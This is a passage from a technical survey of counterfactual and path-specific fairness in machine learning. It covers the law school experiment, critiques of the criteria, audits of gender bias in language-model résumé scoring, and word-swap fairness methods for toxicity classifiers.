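4. For a new person, draw values of U in the same way and average the resulting predictions.

Abduction therefore uses the attribute as an input, but the predictor does not. An employer that deleted the gender field could not run abduction, the first step.

Counterfactual fairness depends on where the causal model comes from. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, and stronger assumptions let the predictor use more information.

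At Level 1, the developer uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. The developer must know which variables A influences but does not need any equations. In hiring, almost no useful variables may remain, since non-descendants such as the word limit on the application form give no information about the applicant.

At Level 2, the developer assumes that a hidden cause, such as skill, affects the observed variables with some randomness. An employer might assume that skill influences the letter, a test score and an interview rating, and estimate skill from all three. The developer should base this assumption on knowledge of the field.

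At Level 3, each observed variable is a function of its causes plus an error term, as in X = A + U. The employer estimates the part that depends on gender, subtracts it and passes the remainder to the predictor. This keeps the most information but relies most heavily on the equations being correct. Applying it to an actual letter would require equations for the prose itself, so researchers who work with text usually construct counterfactual versions of the text instead.

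### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the algorithm on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam score (LSAT) and college grades. The protected attributes were race and sex. The researchers believed both influenced all three measures, so there were no inputs they could use at Level 1.

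Their Level 2 model assumed that a hidden variable, knowledge, affected the exam score and both sets of grades. Their Level 3 model subtracted the estimated effects of race and sex from the exam score and college grades, then predicted from the remainders. They compared these with a model that used everything and one that followed unawareness, testing all four on a fifth of the data:

| Model | Inputs to the predictor | Root mean square error |
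|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, college grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score, college grades | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Remainders after subtracting race and sex | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Part of that increase is intended, because the errors measure distance from actual first-year grades. The researchers assumed those grades were biased, so a model that doesn't predict that bias must score worse.

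However, a fair prediction does not remove the obstacles that affected those grades. Silva acknowledges that a student admitted because of such a prediction may still be more likely to fail, and suggests that institutions should share the burden, for instance by making it easy to transfer to another programme.

To compare fairness, the researchers assumed the Level 2 model was true, generated data for the students with their actual race and sex and with different ones, and checked whether the predicted grades shifted. Both the full and unaware models' predictions shifted for every change of race they tried, though the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted model contained only a weak link from sex to grades and exam scores.

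Unawareness therefore did better here than in the cover-letter example with no bonus. This is probably because race affects the outcome directly in the law school model, and a predictor that includes race learns that effect, as in the table of bonuses. This somewhat supports Höltgen and Oliver's view that adding a protected attribute needs a justification.

The experiment can't show that the fair models would treat real students fairly, because the models were bound to pass a test based on the assumptions used to build them. Kusner and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that causal inference researchers usually evaluate methods on simulated data that fit the methods' assumptions. This defence is reasonable for a new method, but a law school would also need to know whether the assumptions hold for its applicants.

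The usual models assume that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute A. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) question this assumption in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. It implies that the men who apply to law school would, had they been women, look on average like the women who apply. But people whom society discourages from a legal career may never apply, and those who apply anyway may be exceptional.

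Suppose that, in the cover-letter example, women of below-average skill don't apply, while men of every level do. The women's letters now average about 0.8 and the men's average 1, so an employer who compares the averages will conclude that gender changes wording by only 0.2. If the employer then subtracts each group's average, a woman with a skill of 1 gets a score of 0.2 and an equally skilled man gets 1. This method gives both groups the same average score but marks down every woman by 0.8 relative to an equally skilled man.

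Fawkes and colleagues make the same complaint about a disabled applicant who has overcome great difficulty. They say such a model would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a correctly specified model would reflect the achievement, because it would rank the disabled applicant at least as high as a non-disabled one with the same exam score. Both points are sound. In the example, the woman still ranks above a man with an identical letter, as Silva says, but far below a man with the same skill. An employer who fits the model only to applicants cannot discover this error, though the definition itself is not at fault.

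### Does the criterion reduce to demographic parity?

Subtracting group averages looks a lot like demographic parity, which needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are equivalent, and offered a proof in each direction.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the output depends only on U and U has the same distribution in every group, because the output then has the same distribution in every group too. Silva accepts this for the basic case. The implication can fail when the model also uses variables that are correlated with the attribute but are not its descendants. For example, if a causal graph treats the wealth of a child's family at birth as a non-descendant of the child's race, a model may use it and remain counterfactually fair, even though average outputs will differ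 between races.

In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They define its output as the hidden variable u and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing the attribute does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that calling a number a hidden variable does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample carries over to the cover letters. Suppose that each person has two background variables, one that governs how they write as a woman (U₀) and one that governs how they write as a man (U₁). Both are standard normal, with correlation ρ. A woman's letter scores X = U₀ and a man's scores X = 1 + U₁. The predictor X − A has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity whatever the value of ρ. For a woman with a score of 1, the counterfactual depends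 entirely on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | The score she would have had as a man |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 |
| −1 | Exactly −1 |

Only the top row, the original example in which U₀ and U₁ are the same variable, is counterfactually fair. The employer's data look the same in every row because each applicant writes as either a woman or a man, never both.

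Silva is right that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction shows only that a developer who may choose any causal model can choose one that makes a predictor satisfying demographic parity counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that their result concerns a predictor that comes without a causal model, and they cite work by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that the implication fails once someone has specified one. Their theorem is best read as a warning to auditors not to let a developer write the causal model after the predictor. Their title overstates this result, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the equivalence of the two criteria as settled.

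The difference between the criteria matters in practice. For example, *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a university can satisfy demographic parity by admitting only women who faced few barriers.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in models of university admissions where no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. Under those assumptions, unequal admission rates are enough to show that a process is not counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter checked for parity in the law school data by comparing predictions across four groups defined by race and sex. The Level 2 predictions showed no detectable difference. The Level 3 predictions differed far more than chance could explain (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Subtracting the estimated effects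 of race and sex had therefore not made the remainders independent of them, which means the Level 3 equations were wrong for these students.

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) found that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to a group fairness criterion, and that the causal graph determines which one. If the attribute distorts how people record the outcome, as when police detect more of one group's crimes, the equivalent criterion is demographic parity. If the data include people partly because of their outcome, it is equalized odds. If inclusion depends on the features used for prediction, it is calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group. These equivalences assume that causal effects never exactly cancel, which rules out predictors such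 as X − A.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) identified a stricter form of parity that, in their Level 2 setting, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness: a model's outputs must have the same distribution in every group among people of equal ability. For the cover letters, this means comparing men and women of the same skill, the comparison that revealed the gap of 0.8. The result requires a way to calculate ability from the observed features and attribute. It also assumes that a person's counterfactual version gets a fresh draw of luck, so a student whose noisy neighbour spoiled her homework might not have had that neighbour if she had been a man. This assumption stipulates an answer to the kind of question that ρ leaves open.

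### What data cannot settle

The law school check shows that data can refute a structural model, but they can't confirm one, because models that fit the data equally well may imply different counterfactuals for the same person. Even if an experiment could assign gender at random, it would not reveal ρ, since each participant would still write only one letter.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a medical example in which experiments are possible. Patients receive a random dose of a drug, t, between 0 and 10. Their health then varies normally around an average m(t), which is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and her health was 5, well below average. Two models fit the trial perfectly:

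- Health is m(t) + U. Alice has a low U and would also have been below average at a dose of 6, with a health of about 6.9.
- Health is m(t) + U for doses below 5 and m(t) − U for doses above 5. Alice's low U would have helped her at a dose of 6, and her health would have been about 12.6.

Both models imply the same results for any trial, however large, because U and −U have the same distribution. Most people would find the first more natural, but De Lara points out that using it is still a choice, and one that often goes unnoticed. Any model that adds an error term to a group average assumes that people would keep their rank if they changed groups. The cover-letter equation X = A + U and Level 3 in the law school experiment both make this assumption.

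Kusner and colleagues said from the start that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and that developers should treat them as provisional conjectures. Two reasonable people may therefore disagree about whether the same model is fair. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, treats such disagreement as inherent in the criterion, because whether a model meets it always depends on some observer's causal model.

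A developer can rely less on a single conjecture. In a companion paper, Kusner and colleagues proposed training a predictor to be approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. Silva recommends calculating the range of answers that the data and the more credible assumptions allow. An employer who is confident only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 1 could then say that a woman with a score of 1 would have scored between 0.5 and 1 on average as a man. Some employers would accept that range, but others would want a more exact answer, which they could not get from any set of letters.

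## Causal definitions that allow some paths and forbid others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of the protected attribute on the output, including influence through qualifications that a job requires. This caused no problem in the cover-letter example, where men and women were equally skilled. But if belonging to a group affects how much experience people have, a counterfactually fair model must compensate for the missing experience, and an employer may object that the job requires that experience.

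*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) uses graduate admissions at Berkeley to illustrate the problem. The university rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa argues that this influence of gender, through choice of department, is not unfair as far as the university is concerned. It would be unfair for a department to treat equally qualified male and female applicants differently. Counterfactual fairness forbids gender from affecting admission in either way.

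Suppose, for example, that a model scores each résumé as Ŷ = 2Q + W, where Q is years of relevant experience and W measures how assertive the wording is. Belonging to a group (A = 1) lowers Q by 0.5 and W by 0.4. The total effect on the score is 2 × (−0.5) − 0.4 = −1.4, of which −1.0 runs through experience and −0.4 through wording. A member of the group with five years' experience and a wording measure of 3 scores 13. The same person outside the group would have 5.5 years and a measure of 3.4, and would score 14.4. Counterfactual fairness requires these two scores to be equal.

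### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed two definitions that depend on how someone labels the variables in the causal graph. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. An output exhibits unresolved discrimination if a path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If the employer labels experience as resolving, only the path through wording is forbidden. The employer can remove it by ignoring wording, or by adding 0.4 to the wording measure of everyone in the group. If the employer labels nothing as resolving, both paths are forbidden, which gives a causal counterpart of demographic parity.

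The other definition concerns proxies. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) concludes that the term has no single clear definition, since some versions depend on statistical association and others on causal effects or intentions. For Kilbertus and colleagues, a proxy is a descendant of the attribute, such as a name, that someone has decided should not affect the output. A model exhibits no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

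P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)).

Here do(P = p) means intervening to set the proxy to p. The distribution of outputs must be the same whichever value of the proxy everyone is given. If wording is the proxy in the résumé example, the model can't use it at all, because raising W by one point raises every score by one point.

Deleting a proxy from a model's inputs removes its influence only if the proxy doesn't affect another input. Suppose referees rate applicants 0.3 points higher for having a typically male name. A model that receives the rating X but not the name is still influenced by the name through X. If the model also receives the name, it can cancel this effect by using X − 0.3P, where P is 1 for a typically male name and 0 otherwise.

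The two definitions also treat unlabelled variables differently. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the attribute is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, while under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. An employer with five columns of data can label them all, but a letter has hundreds of features that nobody has considered, so the choice of viewpoint determines how most of them are treated.

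Kilbertus and colleagues proved that even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data and predictions can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Two causal graphs can generate identical data even though the predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination under only one of them.

### Path-specific effects

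In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) label paths instead of variables. They define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along paths that someone has ruled out. To isolate such an effect, they use a nested counterfactual, Y(a, M(a′)), where M is a variable on a path between the attribute and the outcome. This counterfactual is the outcome if the attribute were a but M took the value it would have if the attribute were a′.

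A person cannot belong to two groups at once, but an experiment can sometimes produce nearly the same result. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, a nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. Similarly, swapping the name on a résumé changes one signal of race without changing the qualifications.

In the résumé example, the path-specific effect through wording is

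E[Ŷ(Q(0), W(1))] − E[Ŷ(Q(0), W(0))].

This is one average score minus another. In the first, applicants have the experience they would have had outside the group but the wording they would have used inside it. In the second, both experience and wording are as they would have been outside the group. The experience terms cancel, leaving −0.4. Swapping the roles of experience and wording gives −1.0.

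Path-specific fairness requires the effect along the forbidden paths to be zero. Nabi and Shpitser's method allows a small tolerance, and looks for the model that stays closest to the data while keeping the average effect along those paths within that tolerance. Chiappa objects that the method has to average over every variable that a forbidden path runs through, which discards information about individuals. For example, two group members with five years' experience would get the same score even if their wording measures were 3 and 4.

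Chiappa's version requires each person's decision to match the one they would have received if their attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. For the applicant who scored 13, the employer infers that her wording measure would have been 3.4 outside the group, keeps her actual five years of experience, and gives her 2 × 5 + 3.4 = 13.4. A colleague with the same experience and a wording measure of 4 gets 14.4, so the one-point difference between them remains.

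If the equations behind this correction are wrong, the inferred values will still contain information about the group, as the remainders did in the law school experiment. Chiappa therefore trains the model to make its estimates of the hidden variables depend as little as possible on the attribute.

The definitions require different things of the same score:

| Rule | What it requires | Remaining effect of group membership |
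|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The model does not receive group membership | −1.4 |
| Counterfactual fairness | No effect through experience or wording | 0 |
| No unresolved discrimination, with experience resolving | No effect except through experience | −1.0 |
| No proxy discrimination, with wording as the proxy | The score does not respond to wording | −1.0 |
| Path-specific fairness, with the wording path forbidden | The score treats wording as it would have been outside the group | −1.0 |

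### Choosing which paths to allow

Even a complete and correct causal model would show only how large each effect is, such as the −1.0 through experience. People who agree on every effect size can still disagree about whether the employer should allow that effect, and so about whether the score is fair. An employer may say that people with less experience do the job less well, and that it did not cause the group's lack of experience. A critic may reply that group members lack experience because other firms refused to hire them, so rewarding experience prolongs the discrimination.

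Nabi and Shpitser say that which paths are permissible depends on the domain. A fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants, even if gender affects the results equally. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise says that the choice depends on ethical standards and context. It can also depend on who is being judged. Chiappa excuses the college for the effect of department choice, but a school that had steered girls away from certain subjects might deserve blame for the same path.

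Some paths run through both experience and wording. Suppose each year of experience makes people write more assertively and adds 0.2 to the wording measure. Then 0.1 of the group's 0.4 deficit in wording comes from having half a year less experience. That path goes from group to experience to wording to score. It is acceptable if experience is a resolving variable, but forbidden if wording is a proxy.

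### When one sentence carries both paths

Real résumés do not separate experience from wording. For example, an applicant might write, "I helped to run the women's outreach team for four years." The sentence states her experience, describes it modestly and hints at her gender. If an employer's model receives only the text, her gender can affect the score only through the text. Labelling the whole text as resolving would therefore allow every effect of her gender on the score, while labelling it as a proxy would forbid them all.

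To calculate Ŷ(Q(0), W(1)) for her, the employer would need the sentence she would have written with the experience she would have had as a man and the wording she uses as a woman. It also isn't clear which path "helped to run" belongs to. She may have been an assistant, or she may have led the team and described it more modestly than a man would have. If she led the team, a model that infers less experience from the phrase treats a difference in wording as a difference in qualifications.

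Researchers can separate the paths more easily when they write the cues themselves. *Before a Human Reads the Name* added names, honorifics, pronouns and gender-coded descriptions to 2,484 anonymised résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical. On average, models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Another test, on 300 résumés, varied the descriptions separately from the names, honorifics and pronouns, using four models in two recruiter roles. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, and male names, honorifics and pronouns did so in four. Where the names, honorifics and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions for the rest.

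But the descriptions included phrases like "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. A recruiter could reasonably read these as different kinds of experience, so some of the effect attributed to wording may be due to apparent differences in qualifications.

### PopResume

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) avoid the problem by turning columns of data into text. They sampled the gender, race, age, state and education of US workers aged 18 to 44 from a national survey. They estimated years of experience from a second survey and drew names from official records. They then used templates to produce 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

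Yu and colleagues count experience and education as qualifications, and names and states as proxies. This division follows US employment law, under which an employer can defend unequal outcomes by showing that they result from job-related criteria. They call it "one plausible operationalization" and say that other divisions are possible. Because qualifications and proxies may affect each other, the researchers change the two in both orders and average the results.

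Four language models scored the text from 0 to 100, and four models that process images scored pictures of the résumés. These are three of the results for gender, where a positive number favours men:

| Model and job | Total effect | Through qualifications | Through proxies | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, software developers | 0.0 | +1.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, schoolteachers | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
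| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | +1.1 | +2.0 | −6.2 | +5.3 |

An auditor who measured only the total effect would find nothing wrong with GPT-4o mini's scores for software developers, even though that total is made up of three effects of 0.8 to 1.6 points. For Llama's scores of schoolteachers, only the total effect and the effect through qualifications are distinguishable from zero, so an employer might defend the gap in scores as job-related. Of 120 combinations of model, job, attribute and résumé format, 53 showed detectable effects through both qualifications and proxies.

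Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé neither stated the attribute nor included a photo. They suggest that models infer the attribute from details such as names and education, then use it in scoring. That explanation doesn't fit their causal graph, where influence through the name belongs to the proxy path. The templates included almost nothing besides the name that could reveal gender, so it is hard to see how a direct effect could arise.

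Some of the direct effect is probably an artefact of the analysis. Yu and colleagues grouped first names by typical gender (male, female or neutral) and typical age to make estimation stable. Any influence of the exact name that these categories miss can appear as a direct effect. Few men have typically female names, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the name from that of gender. In the Gemini row, two large effects nearly cancel, as one would expect from this problem. The total effects are therefore more reliable than the split between proxies and direct influence.

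The direct effect is easier to interpret when the résumé includes a photo, which shows gender without a name. Adding synthetic photos increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. In one model's scores for construction labourers, it rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points in favour of men.

The templates use the same style for everyone, so *PopResume* can't test the wording path. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their résumés may not fully capture real writing styles.

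### Can a causally fair policy be worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to using these criteria to design decisions. They imagine a college with a limited number of places, whose decision-makers all want more graduates and, to varying degrees, a more diverse student body. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that they would all prefer.

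"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy satisfying path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The result covers counterfactual fairness, the case where every path is forbidden. The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting. It also excludes cases in which many applicants have exactly the same value to the college.

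Under these assumptions, an efficient policy sets a threshold for each group and admits the strongest applicants down to it. If a college rejects a strong applicant and admits a weaker one from the same group, swapping them produces more graduates without changing diversity. Such a threshold policy almost never satisfies fairness constraints.

In some cases, the only fair policy is a lottery. Suppose that a college sees only race and a test score, which is high or low. The applicants with the best chance of admission are white applicants with high scores, at 90%. Had one of them been Black, she would have had a 60% chance of a high score and a 40% chance of a low one. Counterfactual fairness then requires

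0.6 × (chance for Black applicants with high scores) + 0.4 × (chance for Black applicants with low scores) = 90%.

Neither chance can exceed 90%, so both must equal 90%. If every white applicant would have had one of these two scores as a Black applicant, every white applicant must also have a 90% chance. The college must therefore give every applicant the same chance of admission, and if it has places for only a quarter of them, that chance can't exceed 25%.

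Nilforoshan and colleagues found this result in a simulation of 100,000 applicants, under both counterfactual fairness and a path-specific rule that forbade only the path from race through educational opportunities to test scores. Another policy would have produced more graduates and more diversity than the lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

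The lottery result requires the counterfactual score to be uncertain. In the résumé example, group membership lowers every member's score by exactly 1.4, so an employer can satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the cutoff 1.4 points lower for the group. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways. An exact shift corresponds to ρ = 1 in the earlier cover-letter example. The criterion can therefore permit sensible selection or require a lottery depending on the value of ρ, which no data can reveal.

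The lottery result does not apply to versions that compare averages over broader categories of applicants, such as Nabi and Shpitser's. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that the resulting policies are typically still dominated, but their theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be small in a particular case.

A defender of causal criteria can also reject the standard used to compare the policies. Someone who thinks it wrong to lower an applicant's score for her group's way of writing may not accept that more graduates make up for it. The policies that dominate also usually need different thresholds for different groups, which in the United States could invite a claim of disparate treatment. This is a weak argument for path-specific fairness, though, because adding 0.4 to the scores of group members could invite the same claim.

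Nilforoshan and colleagues propose instead that decision-makers state how much they value diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results. They concede that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and getting people to say what they want those decisions to achieve, both difficult in practice.

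## Making counterfactual texts by swapping words or rewriting

To apply any of these causal definitions to a cover letter, an employer has to know what the applicant would have written had her gender been different. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm avoids this requirement by predicting only from the background variables U and variables that gender does not causally affect, but a letter contains hardly any useful variables of the second kind, and there is no agreed way to recover U from it.

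Gender can influence nearly everything about a person's writing, including its topics, vocabulary, punctuation and length. Recovering U is no easier than finding a non-descendant. The employer in the worked example could subtract A because the letter was a single number, but a real letter is a sequence of several hundred words, and nobody has an equation that produces it from gender and skill. An employer could reduce the letter to a few measurements and write equations for those, but a model that receives the whole letter can still pick up gender from whatever the measurements omit.

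Anthis and colleagues point out that the causal structure behind the data is often hard to identify even for one task, and that a general-purpose model would have to account for a great many tasks and populations. When a chatbot scores cover letters, the causal graph has to show how the applicant's gender affects her wording. That graph would be wrong for the same chatbot moderating a forum, where the protected attribute may belong to a group that a comment mentions rather than to the person who wrote it. This is less of a problem for the employer, who has only one task, but the employer still lacks the equation.

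Researchers who work with text therefore tend to skip the equations. They produce a counterfactual text, a version meant to show how the original would read had the protected attribute been different, and compare the model's outputs on the two. The result depends on what the new version changes.

### Changing the words, the impression or the life

"Had she been a man" can refer to the identity words in a letter, to the gender a reader perceives, or to the life the applicant has led. Here is one invented letter rewritten in each sense:

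| What changes | The letter |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | I captained the women's rowing team and helped to run a mentoring scheme for girls. I have five years' experience in sales and am returning from a year's maternity leave. I feel I could contribute to your team. Emily |
| Identity words | I captained the men's rowing team and helped to run a mentoring scheme for boys. I have five years' experience in sales and am returning from a year's maternity leave. I feel I could contribute to your team. Emily |
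| Perceived gender | I captained the men's rowing team and helped to run a mentoring scheme for boys. I have five years' experience in sales and am returning from a year's parental leave. I feel I could contribute to your team. Thomas |
| The applicant's life | I played rugby for the university and led a mentoring scheme for new students. I have six years' experience in sales. I will be an asset to your team. Thomas |

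The word swap changes only the words on its list, which included "women" and "girls" but not "maternity" or first names. The resulting letter has conflicting gender cues, and few people would send one like it. If the model's score changes, the cause may be the change in gender or the inconsistency.

Changing the perceived gender means finding every cue a reader might use while keeping the applicant's history and manner the same. Some cues have no neutral equivalent. Fewer men than women take a year's leave, so "a year's parental leave" may suggest something about Thomas's priorities that "a year's maternity leave" did not suggest about Emily's. The hesitant "I feel I could contribute" stays because it is part of the applicant's manner, although some readers may take it as a sign that a woman wrote the letter.

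Only the last rewrite tries to meet the requirement of counterfactual fairness by holding the background variables fixed and letting gender change everything downstream. It is mostly guesswork, because as a man Emily might still have rowed, taken leave, or become a nurse. Each detail is a causal claim about her. An employer who accepts gender's effect on hiring through experience would want to keep the five years and change only the wording.

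A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it ignores "women's" and the signature but adds points for "I will be an asset", it will give the first three letters the same score and the fourth a higher one.

### Garg and colleagues' word-swap test

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses word swaps as a practical substitute for the causal definition. The task was to predict whether an internet comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Earlier work had traced such errors to the training data, where words like "gay" appear relatively often in toxic comments.

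Let f(x) be the predicted probability that comment x is toxic, and let Φ(x) be the set of its counterfactual texts. Garg and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair, up to a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x).

When Φ swaps one identity term for another, the paper calls this counterfactual token fairness. The definition uses no causal graph or background variables and requires only that the output change very little when the word changes. The paper acknowledges that the method alters identity terms in a text, not anyone's identity. In most comments the altered word describes the subject, so the test also doesn't measure bias against the comments' authors.

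The counterfactual gap measures how much a classifier's scores change between a comment and its counterfactual texts. It is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the counterfactual texts of each comment, and then over all comments. The untreated classifier gave "Some people are" a score of 0.98 with "gay", 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". If those were the only five terms, the gap for "Some people are gay" would be the average of 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, or 0.78. Because the formula takes absolute values, the gap does not show which group the classifier treats worse.

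Garg and colleagues compared three remedies, all of which need a list of identity terms:

- Masking, which they call "blindness", replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. The classifier can tell that a comment mentions a group, but not which one.
- Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped and the original label kept.
- Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the comments alone and adds a penalty to the training objective.

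The penalty applies to the logit g(x), the number that the classifier converts into a probability by f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x))). Training then minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the usual prediction error, y is the correct label, x′ is a randomly chosen counterfactual text and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logits for "gay" and "straight" above are about 3.9 and −3.9, so that pair costs 7.8λ. The only way to avoid the cost is to bring the two logits together. Augmentation applies no such direct pressure, since a classifier can fit both copies tolerably well and still score them differently.

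They trained small neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, ten times for each method, and measured the gaps on short comments from another forum where identity terms are more common. Of the 47 single-word identity terms, 35 were available during training and 12 were held back:

| Method | Non-toxic comments, familiar terms | Non-toxic comments, unseen terms | Toxic comments, familiar terms |
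|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. On terms seen in training, masking eliminates the gap by construction, and strong logit pairing nearly eliminates it. Augmentation did little to reduce the gap, and on a separate set of non-toxic template sentences it raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

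Both methods did much worse on unseen terms. Masking can't replace a word that is missing from its list, so it had almost no effect. The strongest logit pairing cut the gap by about a sixth, compared with 99% on familiar terms. Garg and colleagues describe this as better generalisation, which is true but makes a small improvement sound larger than it is. A moderator who relies on either method has to keep the list of terms up to date.

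A classifier can also have a gap of zero and still give bad scores. The masked classifier gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, above the usual threshold of 0.5 for calling a comment toxic. Its score for "Some people are Jewish" also rose to 0.61, from 0.28, but "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16 because "Christian" was one of the terms held back. The difference between the scores of those last two sentences grew from 0.24 to 0.45. The strongest logit pairing did far better on this example, scoring all five sentences at 0.13 or 0.14.

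Masking and the strongest pairing had mixed effects on equalized odds. They reduced the average difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly passed non-toxic comments, from 0.084 to about 0.04, but increased the difference in how often it caught toxic ones, from 0.082 to about 0.11.

### Asymmetric counterfactuals

Part of that loss comes from pairs that ought to get different scores. People use "That's so gay" as an insult but not "That's so straight", so a good classifier should rate the first as more toxic. Garg and colleagues call such pairs, which differ only in the group mentioned, asymmetric counterfactuals. Forcing their scores to match would leave gay users with less protection from abuse.

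A developer can drop asymmetric pairs from Φ, but someone has to recognise them first, and which pairs count as asymmetric depends on the task and on what readers find offensive. Garg and colleagues used the rough rule that most swaps should leave a non-toxic comment non-toxic, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic precisely because it names a vulnerable group. They therefore concentrated on the gap for non-toxic comments. They concede that the rule misses some cases, because a harmless remark about "black power" becomes a very different one about "white power".

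They also tried applying the logit penalty only to non-toxic comments, hoping that the classifier would still distinguish groups in toxic ones, but with λ = 1 the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The reason appears to be that the penalty makes the embeddings of identity terms more alike, so the classifier has little basis for distinguishing "gay" from "straight" in any comment. In the untreated classifier, the average similarity between the vectors for two identity terms was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that they point the same way. Training with the penalty on non-toxic comments alone raised it to 0.81 at λ = 5.

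To see what errors this caused, Garg and colleagues compared a classifier trained with the strongest version of logit pairing to the untreated classifier, using comments that contained identity terms. The treated classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the untreated one caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The treated classifier also got 20 comments right that the untreated one got wrong, and none of these had an asymmetric counterfactual.

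The paper attributes a large part of the loss to asymmetry, but by one person's judgement, asymmetry explains only 27 of the 83 comments, about a third. The untreated classifier may have caught some of the other 56 only because it treated the mere mention of a group as a warning sign, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

Hiring also has asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, a synagogue looking for a rabbi should score a letter differently if "Jewish" is changed to "Muslim".

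### Swapping several words together

Swapping a single word often makes it inconsistent with the rest of the sentence. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church, which becomes either a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. The remedy is to change related words together. From "She is going to church", Lohia produces "He is going to church", "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple".

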